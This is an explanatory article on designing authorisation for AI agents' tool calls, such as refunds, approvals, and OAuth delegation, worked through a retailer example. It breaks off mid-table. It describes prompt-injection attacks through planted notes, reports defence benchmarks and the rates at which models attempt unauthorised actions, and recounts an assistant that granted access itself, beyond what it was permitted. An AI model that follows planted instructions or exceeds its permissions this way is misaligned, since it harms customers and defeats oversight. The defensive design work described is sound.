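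The Model Context Protocol uses identifiers of this kind for slow tool calls. Under its *Tasks* feature, a server can answer a call with a task ID instead of a result. The client, which is the agent's side of the connection, then uses the ID to check progress, answer questions or cancel the work. In *SEP-2663*, the proposal for this design, Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain that a server should tie each task to some form of authorisation, but that this is often impossible, which leaves the task ID as the only defence. An earlier version of the protocol had sessions that could have served this purpose, but the current one has none.

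The published rules require task IDs that outsiders cannot guess, but they do not require an ownership check. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security testing company Mindgard, traces the omission to a paragraph in the proposal's security section that the published text leaves out. That paragraph required servers to check on every request that the client had permission to access the task. The published text repeats the section's other three points word for word.

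If a server checked only the task ID, anyone who had it could read the task's result, answer questions raised during the task or cancel it. Mindgard acknowledges that the core protocol requires servers to validate access tokens, but a valid token shows only that a user may use the server, not that a particular task belongs to them. Mindgard thinks the omission was unintentional and has raised it with the maintainers.

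Making IDs hard to guess helps, but people copy them into logs and support tickets, and the model may have them in its context. Mindgard recommends that servers check the authenticated user on every request. It also recommends returning the same error for another user's task and a task that does not exist, so that nobody can use the replies to find out which IDs are real.

The retailer's platform could handle Alice's message like this.

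1. It verifies that WhatsApp sent the message and reads the sender's phone number.
2. It finds that the number is linked to staff number 207.
3. It looks up task 8841 and checks that the same staff member owns it.
4. It checks that the task hasn't expired and looks up Alice's current role.
5. It creates a new binding record with WhatsApp as the channel and her direct chat as the conversation.
6. It stops the Slack session from acting on the task, so that the two sessions cannot both issue the refund.

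If Bob sent the same words, the platform would stop at step 3 and tell him that it could not find the task. The platform could avoid numbers by showing Alice a list of her open tasks after identifying her.

The new record should keep the task's original expiry of 14:30, or Alice could extend it indefinitely by moving between channels. It should not copy the old list of permitted tools, because the retailer might allow less from a phone than from a managed laptop. The platform needs to move only the order number and the state of the refund here, as the full Slack transcript might include private details that the task does not need.

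Alice might answer the agent's question on Slack just before she switches to WhatsApp. Under the protocol, each question in a task has its own key, and the server should ignore a second answer to the same question, so answering again on WhatsApp should have no effect. Cancelling is less certain, because a server has to acknowledge a request to cancel but need not stop the work, and the refund might finish first. The agent should wait for the task's final status before telling Alice that it has cancelled the refund.

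### Approving a refund from a phone

The warehouse confirms the return at 14:06. Suppose the retailer also requires a support lead to approve any refund above £25, and the kettle cost £38. Alice named the order but not the amount in her original request, so the platform needs her approval for the final payment.

An approval should cover one action with fixed details. The platform can store it as

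A = (approver, action, arguments, task, expiry, nonce)

where the nonce allows the approval to count only once. A proposed call c at time t may use A only if

action(c) = action, arguments(c) = arguments, task(c) = task, t < expiry, and the nonce is unused

The platform must also confirm that the approver is still allowed to approve this action. The fields for Alice's refund would be as follows.

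| Field | Value | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Alice, staff number 207 | Bob approving the refund himself |
| Action | `issue_refund` | The agent using the approval for another tool |
| Arguments | Order 1042, £38, original payment card | A change to the order, the amount or the destination |
| Task | 8841 | The agent using the approval in another task |
| Expiry | 14:20 | The agent acting on an approval Alice gave hours ago |
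| Nonce | A random value | A second refund from the same approval |

The approval then goes through these steps.

1. The model proposes the refund, and the platform holds the call and stores the exact values.
2. The platform writes a message from those values and sends it to Alice's linked WhatsApp number. The model does not write any part of it.
3. Alice opens the link in the message, and the platform checks that she is signed in as staff number 207.
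4. The page shows the order, the amount and the card from the stored request, and she presses "Approve".
5. The platform checks her current role and the expiry time, and marks the approval as used in the same operation.
6. It sends the stored call to the payment system with a unique reference.
7. If the connection fails before a reply arrives, it tries again with the same reference, and the payment system returns the original result instead of paying twice.

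If the model changed the amount to £83 after step 4, the values would not match, and the platform would have to ask Alice again. If the payment system refused the refund, the agent should tell her that her approval went through but the refund did not.

Vivek Vuppala, who has built AI products for companies, recommends a similar design in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. In one of his team's tests, a tester told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was close. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to grant the access itself, even though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

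In Vuppala's design, the agent may only submit the request that the employee confirmed. A separate service makes the change after the right person approves it, using credentials that the agent never has. He suggests testing such a system with three runs. The first is a normal approval. In the second, the agent tries to fulfil an urgent request directly, and nobody's access should change. In the third, a lost reply is followed by a retry, and only one request should be created.

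### Why a "yes" in chat can be weak evidence

The agent could ask "Shall I refund £38?" and wait for Alice to reply "yes". This is quick and often adequate, but the reply can be ambiguous. If two refunds are waiting, the model might apply the "yes" to the wrong one. In a group, Bob might write "yes" to answer someone else's question.

An approval given in the same chat as the request also has the same weakness, so it adds little if the concern is that someone else controls the account. In AppOmni's demonstration, the ServiceNow agent needed authorisation before it assigned the administrator role, and the impersonator gave it in the same conversation as the request. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents tried to confirm their owner's identity through an account that an impostor might have controlled.

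The platform could keep the approval in the chat by showing Alice one pending refund with a button that carries the request's identifier. Ordinary software would then check that the click came from her account and belonged to that refund. This removes the ambiguity about which refund she is approving, but it doesn't help if a thief has her unlocked phone.

An agent's report of an approval is weaker still. The model may have misread a reply, relied on a planted note or, as in Dwyer's case, written the approval itself. The platform should rely only on its own approval records, and the agent must not be able to create or alter them. An agent that controlled a browser where Alice was signed in could press "Approve" itself, and the record would look genuine.

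### What a passkey adds

For larger refunds, the retailer could require a passkey, a private key that Alice's phone or password manager keeps for one website. After she presses "Approve", the platform sends a random challenge. She unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, face or PIN, and her device uses it to sign the challenge. The platform checks the signature with the matching public key.

The agent cannot produce this signature by writing text or pressing a button, and neither can someone who has taken over only her WhatsApp account. A fake website can't use the passkey either, because the browser offers it only to the site it belongs to. If the platform creates a new challenge for each refund and stores it with the request, the signature will be valid only for that refund.

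A passkey does not show that Alice read the details or made a good decision. If a faulty page displayed £38 when the stored request was for £380, she could still sign the request. The page therefore has to show the stored values, and the platform has to use exactly those values when it carries out the request. Vuppala considers an ordinary signed-in session sufficient for routine requests, and would use a passkey or a biometric check for riskier ones.

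### Delay and approval fatigue

Approvals take time and can fail because the approver is busy. If Alice doesn't see the message until 14:25, the approval request will have expired and the customer will have to wait. The platform should refuse the refund by default and, if company policy names another support lead, offer to ask that person.

Frequent requests can also make people less careful, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose the retailer issues 120 refunds a day and Alice needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take her 40 minutes, and she might start pressing "Approve" without reading. If only 12 exceeded £100, requiring approval only above that amount would reduce the work to four minutes. A manipulated agent could then issue many £99 refunds without approval, so the threshold also needs a limit on the daily total.

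Grouping forty refunds into one request would save clicks, but a wrong order would be easier to miss. Grouping makes more sense for similar refunds that the platform has already checked against its records, with anything unusual shown separately. The platform should also avoid asking the same question twice. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients recognise repeated questions within a task, so that users don't see them again. A limit on pending requests would stop an attacker from repeatedly prompting Alice until she accepted a request just to stop the prompts.

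Binding each approval to exact values is better supported than any particular rule for how often to ask. Software can reliably compare an amount or an expiry time, but Alice may miss a wrong amount if she isn't paying attention. Vuppala gives no figures on how carefully people read requests, and AppOmni's demonstration concerned impersonation, not approver fatigue. The retailer could measure this by occasionally sending its support leads a harmless test request with an obvious error, such as a refund larger than the order, and counting how many they reject. If they approved most of these, the retailer would do better to ask less often and set tighter limits on what the agent can do without asking.

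## Setting and checking the values in each tool call

Nobody has time to approve every call, so the platform needs limits of its own. A list of permitted tools is too coarse. Alice's list includes `issue_refund`, which covers both a £38 refund to the customer's card and a £380 refund to a stranger's account. The two calls differ only in their arguments, the input values sent with the tool's name.

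### Three kinds of argument

The platform can supply some arguments itself, such as the user, the tenant and the reply destination, so that the model never fills them in. It can let the model propose others, such as an order number or an amount, and check them against a policy before running the call. The remaining arguments are free text, such as the wording of a message, which software can clean up but can't reliably judge.

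| Tool | Platform supplies | Model proposes, platform checks | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Requester, tenant | Order number | None |
| `issue_refund` | Requester, tenant, payment card | Order number, amount | Reason for the refund |
| `send_message` | Channel, conversation | None | Message |

For some arguments, the retailer can choose between having the platform fill in the value and letting the model propose one to be checked. The platform can already find the payment card in the order's payment record, and if it fills the card in from there, nobody has to write or maintain a rule for checking it. A search phrase may look like free text but still determine which customers' records the tool returns, so the platform should check those records against what the requester may see.

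A tool's schema can't replace these checks. It can require an account number to be a string, but someone else's account number would also pass. *Session-Aware MCP Tools for Multi-User Agent Systems* (2026), a practitioner's design guide, describes failures in which every call is well formed. In one, a tool works on the wrong copy of a code repository because the model supplied the path. In another, a cache that stores results under the tool's name alone returns one tenant's data to another. The same could happen on a platform serving two retailers if both had an order 1042. The guide recommends sending the session, tenant and user with each call, outside the arguments that the model can see, and including the tenant in every cache key. It reports no tests of this design.

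### Fixing the reply destination

The retailer could define its messaging tool as `send_message(to, text)` or as `send_message(text)`. Suppose Alice asks on Slack for the delivery address on order 1042, and an attacker has planted a note in the order instructing the agent to send the address to the attacker's phone number. With the first version, the model can put that number in `to`, and the retailer needs a rule to catch it. The second version has no destination field. The platform takes the channel and conversation from the binding record, so the message goes to Alice's direct messages regardless of the note.

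This also means the agent can't write to anyone else, even when it should. If the retailer wants the agent to tell customers about their refunds, the retailer could add `notify_customer(order, text)`. The model would propose the order, the platform would check that the order belongs to the task, and the customer's address would come from the retailer's records.

GitHub uses fixed destinations in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents in response to events in a code repository, such as a new issue (a bug report or request with its own comment thread). According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent's comments go by default to the issue, discussion or pull request (a proposed code change) that started the run. An operator can set another fixed target by number. The setting `"*"` removes the restriction, and the agent must then supply the number itself, according to GitHub Next's *safe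 outputs*.

Even under `"*"`, the agent can edit an existing comment only if the comment's ID is on a list. GitHub tells operators to fill this list from trusted workflow data, not from the agent's output. The default limit is one comment per run. For Linear, a separate issue tracker, the operator's configuration fixes the target of comments and updates.

A fixed destination controls who receives a message but not what it contains. If a stranger opened the issue, the stranger gets the reply, and on a public repository anyone can read it. The platform therefore has to restrict what the agent reads for a requester as well as where it writes. If the agent could look up salaries for Bob, sending the reply only to Bob would not protect them.

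Links can also leak information. A manipulated model might include a link to an attacker's server with the customer's postcode in the web address. If the chat app fetched the link to make a preview, the attacker would receive the postcode even though the message went only to Alice. GitHub allows up to 50 links in a comment by default, strips hidden HTML comments and limits which users a comment can notify. For the retailer, a short list of permitted sites would be safer than a limit on the number of links, because one link is enough to leak a customer's address.

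### Hidden arguments in agent frameworks

An agent framework is a library that runs the tool-call loop for the developer. In LangChain, a widely used framework, a developer can add a parameter called `runtime` to a tool. As LangChain's *Tools* explains, the framework leaves this parameter out of the schema it sends to the model and fills it in when the tool runs. Through `runtime`, the tool can read the context, a set of values that the application passes in at the start of a run and that stays fixed afterwards. The retailer could write its messaging tool like this, with `Binding` holding the binding record and `deliver` sending the message:

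```python
@tool
def send_message(text: str, runtime: ToolRuntime[Binding]) -> str:
    """Reply in the current conversation."""
    record = runtime.context
    return deliver(record.channel, record.conversation, text)
```

The tool definition sent to the model has one argument, `text`. LangChain's older guide *How to pass run time values to a tool* warns that letting the model control the user ID may create a security risk.

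OpenAI's Agents SDK similarly lets the application pass a context object to each run. Tools can read this object, but OpenAI's *Context management* states that the SDK does not send it to the model. Code can change the object during a run, so the retailer should make the fields from its binding record read-only. Vercel's *Pass state to AI SDK tools and agents with context* describes a version in which each tool receives only its own context, so a third-party tool can't read the payment system's credentials.

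These features deliver a user ID to the tool, but the application still has to establish that the ID is correct. Developers can also choose not to use the features. In another example on the same LangChain page, the tool `get_user_info` takes `user_id` from the model even though it has access to `runtime`. That is harmless in a demonstration of long-term memory, but at the retailer it would let Bob ask for anyone's record.

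LangChain's page also describes state, which can change during a conversation, and shows a tool writing a name supplied by the model into that state. The retailer should therefore take identity from the context and never from the state. On LangChain's agent server, tools can also read the authenticated user. This value is missing when developers run the agent locally, so a tool should refuse to act without it instead of skipping the check.

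### What three frameworks check by default

Hidden arguments cover the values the platform already has. The model still supplies the order number and amount, so the platform has to check them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether popular frameworks do this. The audit covered public versions of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It looked for code that runs between the model's proposal and the tool, compares the call's values with an authorisation rule, and refuses the call if no rule allows it.

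All three provide capability gating, so a developer can choose which tools the agent has. None provides per-call authorisation by default.

- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, generally check the form of its inputs and run it. A developer can add a human approval step, but the standard callbacks only observe a call and can't reliably veto it.
- LlamaIndex finds the tool by name and passes it the model's values. If no such tool exists, the model receives a "not found" result, and LlamaIndex does not treat the attempt as a security event.
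- The Stripe toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what those actions can reach. Within these limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency, customer and redirect address that the model supplied.

Mellafe Zuvic also built LangChain tools for an imaginary merchant and gave the framework a prepared model output instructing it to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change. A matching test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. These tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call, but because the output was prepared, they don't show how often a model would propose one.

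Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as reasons to harden the frameworks and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of them. The audit did not cover Stripe's hosted server, which may have further checks. A general framework can't contain the retailer's refund limit, but it could block any tool that moves money until the developer supplies a rule. A developer who forgot the check would then get an error during development. For now, the retailer should assume that its framework will run any well-formed call to an enabled tool.

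### How ScopeGate checks a refund

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a piece of ordinary code that allows or denies each proposed call. It involves no language model. Suppose the retailer's refund tool did take a destination account from the model, and a planted note led the model to propose this call:

`issue_refund(order=1042, amount=38, account="acct_999")`

ScopeGate would run its checks in order.

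1. **Tool:** The policy lists `issue_refund`, so the check continues. ScopeGate denies any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. **Argument values:** The policy allows order 1042 and the account that paid for it. `acct_999` is not an allowed account, so ScopeGate denies the call and the payment system never receives it.

If the model had proposed the customer's own account, two more checks would follow.

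3. **Money limit:** The amount must be an ordinary finite number between zero and the limit, say £200.
4. **Idempotency key:** The platform must have supplied the unique reference that prevents a double payment.

ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every check, and it denies the call if any check causes an error. For a refund, the rule is

allow(c) ⇔ tool(c) ∈ P ∧ (args(c)[k] ∈ A_k for every restricted k) ∧ finite(a) ∧ 0 ≤ a ≤ L ∧ key present

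where c is the call, P is the set of tools in the policy, A_k is the set of allowed values for argument k, a is the amount and L is the limit.

In the published algorithm, the idempotency key is the only session fact that affects the decision, so the platform would have to use the binding record to load Alice's policy or Bob's before ScopeGate runs. The algorithm checks only that a key is present. If the platform generated a new key for every proposal, the model could propose the same refund twice and both payments would go through. A key derived from the task and the order number would prevent this.

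### Tests of ScopeGate

In the first test, ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 prepared attempts to get past the check. The attempts included account names with different capitals, invisible characters or lookalike letters, as well as values of the wrong type, misspelt tool names, unusual amounts and missing keys.

This test had already exposed a bug in an earlier version. Programming languages have a numeric value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so a rule that denies amounts greater than £200 lets NaN through. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be finite and within the range, which excludes NaN. The bug shows why a rule should define what it allows and deny everything else.

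In a second test, an attacking model, GLM-5.2, made 40 attempts and received ScopeGate's reason after each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorised calls the model proposed. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed.

ScopeGate also denied none of ten legitimate calls, five from each of two models. This is weak evidence about false denials, because a check that wrongly denied a quarter of all legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The retailer's own false denials would depend mainly on its policy, for example on whether the list of orders includes the one Alice means.

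Mellafe Zuvic wrote the check, the policy and the prepared attacks. Comparing a value with a short list is simple, so the attacks mostly test for programming errors such as the NaN bug. They can't show that an operator has put the right values on the list.

### How often models propose unauthorised calls

A separate test by Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action when the attacker presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The test environment blocked every real action, so no attempt led to a breach.

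GPT-4o mini attempted the action in every trial, GLM-5.2 in 8.7% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. Both groups included models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic decided which models counted as cheap. The comparison between the groups has no confidence interval and does not show which models companies use for their agents.

The wording of the attack also mattered. In a paired test, Mistral Large attempted 2.7% of the actions when the instruction was crude and 45.9% when it appeared to serve the task. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, showed the opposite pattern in Spanish, dropping from 24% to 4%, though the way it was connected to the tools may have affected this. All the paired scenarios were single exchanges written by one person, so the results can't be used to predict how often the retailer's own agent would fail. They are still a reason not to rely on a model's record against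 crude attacks, especially if the retailer chooses a cheap model.

### Keeping the policy away from the model

A check on values works only if the attacker can't change the list of allowed values. Suppose the retailer had its agent read recent emails and list the accounts that may receive refunds. An attacker's email could cause the model to add `acct_999` to the list and later propose a refund to that account. ScopeGate would find the account on the list and allow the refund.

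Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This rules out lists that someone prepared with a model's help before the session, as well as updates based on a model's output during it. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation.

This rule is clear but hard to follow for open-ended work. Suppose Alice writes, "Refund the kettle on order 1042, and the replacement we sent if he paid for that too." The agent has to call `read_order` to learn that the replacement is order 1077. A policy that allowed only order 1042 would block the second refund, and one that allowed any order would allow a refund on any order an attacker named in a note.

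### How ToolFence grants permissions nobody foresaw

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, let a model write the policy but control what it reads. Before the agent starts, a separate model receives the user's authenticated request and the operator's reviewed tool descriptions. It never sees emails, web pages or tool results, so a planted note can't influence it. It turns the request into a set of capabilities, each of the form

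γ = (tool, op, ef, r, E, κ, {p_i ↦ β_i})

Here op is the operation and ef is its type of effect, such as a read or a money transfer. The flag r marks whether the capability is reusable, E is the evidence required, κ is the number of permitted uses, and β_i is the rule for argument p_i. Each argument rule is one of three kinds.

- An attested value must match the request, or a trusted record fixed beforehand.
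- A derived value must come from a named field in the result of a named tool during the current session.
- A free value is one the agent may choose, because it has no bearing on authority.

If Alice asked for a full refund on order 1042, the order number would be attested, the amount could be derived from the order's total, and the reason would be free. The number of uses would be one. Naming the total field matters because `read_order` also returns the customer's notes, where an attacker could write a different amount.

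When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code tests

g = StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ_free > 0)

Each tool call must come at the right stage of the task, match the permitted tool and effect, and satisfy the rule for each argument. The permission must also have at least one use left, which the code reserves before the call runs. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether a refund, for example, went through, the use stays reserved, so the agent can't simply try again. Li and colleagues describe the rules as a Petri net, a mathematical model in which tokens enable steps. A tool result can supply a value to check, but it can't create a token that grants authority.

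If a call fails because no capability covers it, ToolFence records it as a pending proposal. Another isolated model then reviews the proposal and its exact values. If the model approves, ToolFence adds a capability limited to that task and those values, and the agent has to propose the call again. In Alice's request, the agent could gain permission to refund order 1077 this way.

ToolFence also saves the general form of an approved capability, without its values, for later sessions. A saved form for refunds might require the order number to come from the user's request, and the code would still check the number against each new request.

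### What the ToolFence tests found

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with up to 11 other defences on four benchmarks. ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in each of the 15 combinations of benchmark and model that they completed. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Max, in percent.

| Benchmark | Where the attack comes from | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
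|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Data the agent reads | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

Two other defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. CaMeL runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each value came from. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

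Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the checks on argument values, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add capabilities during a task, attack success was about the same, at 4.8%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. Having a model judge every call instead gave 7.0% attack success and needed about three times as many judgements per task. On this benchmark, the fixed checks on values provided most of the security, and the reviewed additions helped the agent complete more tasks under attack.

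Another test measured how narrow each added capability needs to be. When a grant named only the tool, the system accepted 89% of unauthorised proposals. Adding rules for the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to under 2%, and every legitimate proposal still passed. The drop was this large partly because Li and colleagues added many proposals to the test data that came at the wrong stage or tried to reuse a permission.

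The five unauthorised proposals that still got through came from one banking task. The user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a new landlord, so the value came from the right source. The same would happen if a fraudster telephoned Alice and persuaded her to type the wrong order number.

AgentLAB exposed a more general weakness in the reviewing model, which sometimes granted permissions that were too broad when attackers spread instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task. The reviewer doesn't read the attacker's text, but it receives proposals from an agent that does. This result supports Mellafe Zuvic's concern about letting a model extend the policy. The AgentDojo attacks were standard templates and the AgentLAB attacks did not adapt to the defence, so attacks designed for ToolFence's reviewer might succeed more often.

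The retailer could combine the two approaches by letting a model add permissions only within limits that a person has set. The reviewing model could let the agent read order 1077 for Alice, but a refund on that order would need her approval. In Bob's session, no grant could add `issue_refund`, because his role doesn't include it.

### Running exactly the call that passed

The values could still change between the check and the payment, for example if the agent's code rebuilt the request. Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, proposes binding each permission to a digest, a short code computed from the arguments. If x stands for the arguments,

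d = SHA-256(canon(x))

where canon puts them into one standard form, so that the order of the fields makes no difference. The platform stores d with a permission that, like Alice's approvals, expires and works only once. Immediately before the call runs, it computes the digest again from the values it is about to use, and refuses the call if the two digests differ.

Das applies this procedure to the tool-call formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Model Context Protocol and covers several cases that a simple loop could get wrong.

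- A model may propose several calls in one message. The platform has to check each one, so permission to search does not also permit a payment.
- Models produce their output gradually. The platform must wait for the complete call, because the start of an amount such as "150" might read "15".
- Another server may offer a tool with the same name. The permission therefore includes the server's identity.
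- The platform may crash after marking a permission as used but before making the call. It must not make the call when it restarts.

The last rule could leave a customer without a refund, but it prevents a double payment, and staff can look into the missing refund.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and this one comes from a single inventor, who notes a related patent application. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027. Das estimates that the check would add at most a few milliseconds but reports no measurements. A matching digest shows only that the arguments are the ones that passed the policy check. If the policy wrongly allowed `acct_999`, the digest would match and the money would still go to the attacker.

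### Where to put the check

The check can run inside the agent's process, in a separate program on the same machine, or on another host.

| Placement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Easiest to add, with no network delay | Other code in the process may call the payment system directly |
| Beside it, in a separate program | Can hold the credentials outside the agent's process | Someone who controls the machine may reach both programs |
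| On another host | The agent's machine has no credentials to steal | Adds delay and another service to maintain |

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate only inside the agent's process, but argues that it is equally secure in all three places if every call with side effects passes through it and the agent can't influence the policy. The argument rests on the assumption that the attacker controls text but not code. That assumption is weaker when the agent has a shell, because a planted instruction can lead it to run commands that might read a payment key or edit the policy file. Das warns that a check inside a compromised process is only as strong as the barriers around the other routes to the tool. He recommends keeping credentials away from code that could skip the check, or giving them to a separate program that performs the check.

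GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) puts the agent and the check in separate jobs. The agent's job has read-only access, and the agent writes its requests to a file. A second job, which has write permission but no direct contact with the agent, reads the file, applies the limits and carries out the permitted requests. Someone who took over the agent's job would find no credentials there for changing the repository. GitHub acknowledges that a manipulated agent could still write plausible but inappropriate comments within its limits. The specification is a working draft and has no official conformance tests yet.

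This design suits an agent that posts its results at the end of a run. It would be awkward for the retailer, because Alice wants to know whether the refund went through, and the agent receives only confirmation that the system has recorded its request. A gateway on another host, as in aiAuthZ, can check the call and return the payment system's response while she waits.

Wherever the retailer puts the check, the agent must have no route to the payment system that bypasses it, as the tests of aiAuthZ showed. The retailer should remove any shell, general web-request tool or signed-in browser from the support agent, which doesn't need them. For tools on Model Context Protocol servers, Das puts the check in the client, so that one check covers every server the agent can reach.

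When the model's provider runs a tool on its own servers, as Anthropic does with web search, the call never reaches the retailer's software, so the retailer can't check the arguments first. A search query could contain a customer's address. Das requires operators to list such tools as open routes around the check. The retailer could also turn off web search in any session that can read orders.

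## Proving the binding to other services and agents

The binding record is in the retailer's database, so other companies can't consult it. Suppose a separate payment company makes the refunds, and the platform has so far called it with the retailer's credentials. The payment company has had to assume that the retailer checked each call. To check a call itself, it would need to know which user the agent is acting for, which agent is acting, what the user has permitted, and whether the caller is the rightful holder of the credential.

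The platform could pass on a token from Alice's own login. The payment company would then see only Alice, and its logs would attribute the agent's refunds to her. South calls this impersonation and recommends delegated authority instead, in which the agent proves what the user has delegated to it and remains identifiable as separate from the user.

### A token for Alice's refund

Three extensions to OAuth can supply the missing facts. Each has its own RFC, a numbered document in the series that contains the internet's technical standards.

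- Token Exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade existing tokens for a new one. The platform sends one token for Alice and one for the agent to the retailer's authorisation server, the service that issues its tokens. It gets back a token that identifies both.
- Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) describe the permitted action in structured fields instead of a broad scope such as `refunds.write`.
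- DPoP (RFC 9449), short for "demonstrating proof of possession", makes a token usable only with a particular private key.

Once Alice has approved the £38 refund, the platform could obtain a token like this simplified one:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "payments.example",
  "sub": "staff-207",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
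    "identifier": "order-1042",
    "amount": "38.00 GBP"
  }],
  "exp": "14:20",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the platform's public key" }
}
```

| What the payment company needs to know | Field |
|---|---|
| Who issued the token, and for which service | `iss`, `aud` |
| Which user the agent is acting for | `sub` |
| Which agent is acting | `act` |
| What the user has permitted, and until when | `authorization_details`, `exp` |
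| Whether the caller is the rightful holder | `cnf`, with a proof sent alongside the token |

The authorisation server signs the whole token, so nobody can change the amount without invalidating it. RFC 9396 leaves the meaning of a type such as `refund` to the services that use it, so the retailer and the payment company would have to agree on what it means. The payment company must also compare the order and amount in the token with those in the request. If the payment company checked only the signature, the agent could use this token to refund £380.

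The authorisation server should issue the token only for an approval the platform has stored. Otherwise, the signature might only certify values the model chose. The token also remains valid until 14:20, so the payment company still needs a unique reference to prevent a second refund.

### Making a stolen token useless

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. Anyone who has one can use it over any connection (Krishnan, 2026, *TLS-Session-Bound-Tokens*). If a faulty tool wrote Alice's token to a log, anyone who could read the log could request the refund. DPoP prevents this in four steps.

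1. The platform creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The authorisation server puts a hash of the matching public key in the token's `cnf` field.
3. With each call, the platform signs a short proof containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The payment company verifies the signature, compares the key with the hash in `cnf`, and rejects a proof that is too old or that it has already seen.

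Someone who has only the token can't complete step 3, but someone who controls the platform's machine could, because the key is stored there. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the order and the amount, so it can't replace the comparison with `authorization_details`. Alternatively, RFC 8705 ties the token to the certificate the client uses in TLS, the usual encryption for internet traffic.

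### Session identifiers in the Model Context Protocol

The retailer might reach the payment company through a Model Context Protocol server. In the 2025 version of the protocol, a server could assign a session identifier, which the client returned in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The revision of 28 July 2026 removes both the header and the protocol's sessions, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says that maintainers will have to change servers built around session identifiers.

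The change makes servers easier to run, because any copy of a server can handle any request. A server that needs to remember something between calls creates a handle, such as a `basket_id`, and returns it as a tool result. The model passes the handle as an ordinary argument in later calls. In a post on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes this as often more powerful than the old session state.

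It also lets a manipulated model change the identifier. If a planted note contained another customer's `basket_id`, the model could copy it into a call, so the server has to check the handle's owner on every request, as with a task ID. Ordinary client software returned the old session identifiers, so they did not pass through the model.

A server's list of tools also no longer varies between connections. The retailer's platform should therefore itself remove `issue_refund` from Bob's session, rather than rely on a server to keep track of who connected.

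The protocol uses OAuth tokens for authentication. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that its authorisation rules require each token to name the server it is for, so the agent can't use the courier's token on the payment company's server. Servers check tokens outside the client's model, and the tokens can be short-lived. But the rules provide no way to narrow authority when one agent passes work to another, or to trace that work back through the agents to a person.

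Clients should also identify themselves in each request, but a name that a client supplies doesn't prove who is calling. South points out that, as of October 2025, the protocol also doesn't standardise how a server authenticates to the service behind it on the agent's behalf, for example when the retailer's server has to call Salesforce or GitHub. Developers often write their own method.

### Valid credentials in the wrong context

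A service can verify all of a request's credentials correctly and still accept them for a different tenant, task, target or agent than it intended. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this context diversion.

Suppose the retailer runs a British shop and an Irish shop as separate tenants at the payment company, and both have an order 1042. Alice has approved a refund at the British shop. A planted note leads the agent to send her grant, the signed statement of what she permitted, to the Irish shop's refund address. The signature is genuine, the platform holds the right key, the connection is secure and the order number matches. If the payment company checked only these things, it would send £38 to the stranger in Ireland who placed the other order 1042.

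Okutomi's remedy depends on separating observed values from expected values. The service takes observed values from material it has received and verified, such as the tenant named in the grant, and expected values from its own policy, such as the tenant it has registered for this refund address. Here the observed tenant is the British shop and the expected tenant is the Irish one, so the payment company refuses the refund.

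The comparison is useless if both values have the same origin. If the payment company took the expected tenant from a field the agent filled in, the agent could write "British shop" and the values would match. Okutomi includes this case in a minimum set of tests and requires the service to reject the request even though it has correctly authenticated the other end of the connection.

The draft groups the checks under eight labels. The last column applies them to Alice's refund.

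| Label | What the service checks | Alice's refund |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The live connection and the endpoint at its other end | The retailer's platform, with nobody in between |
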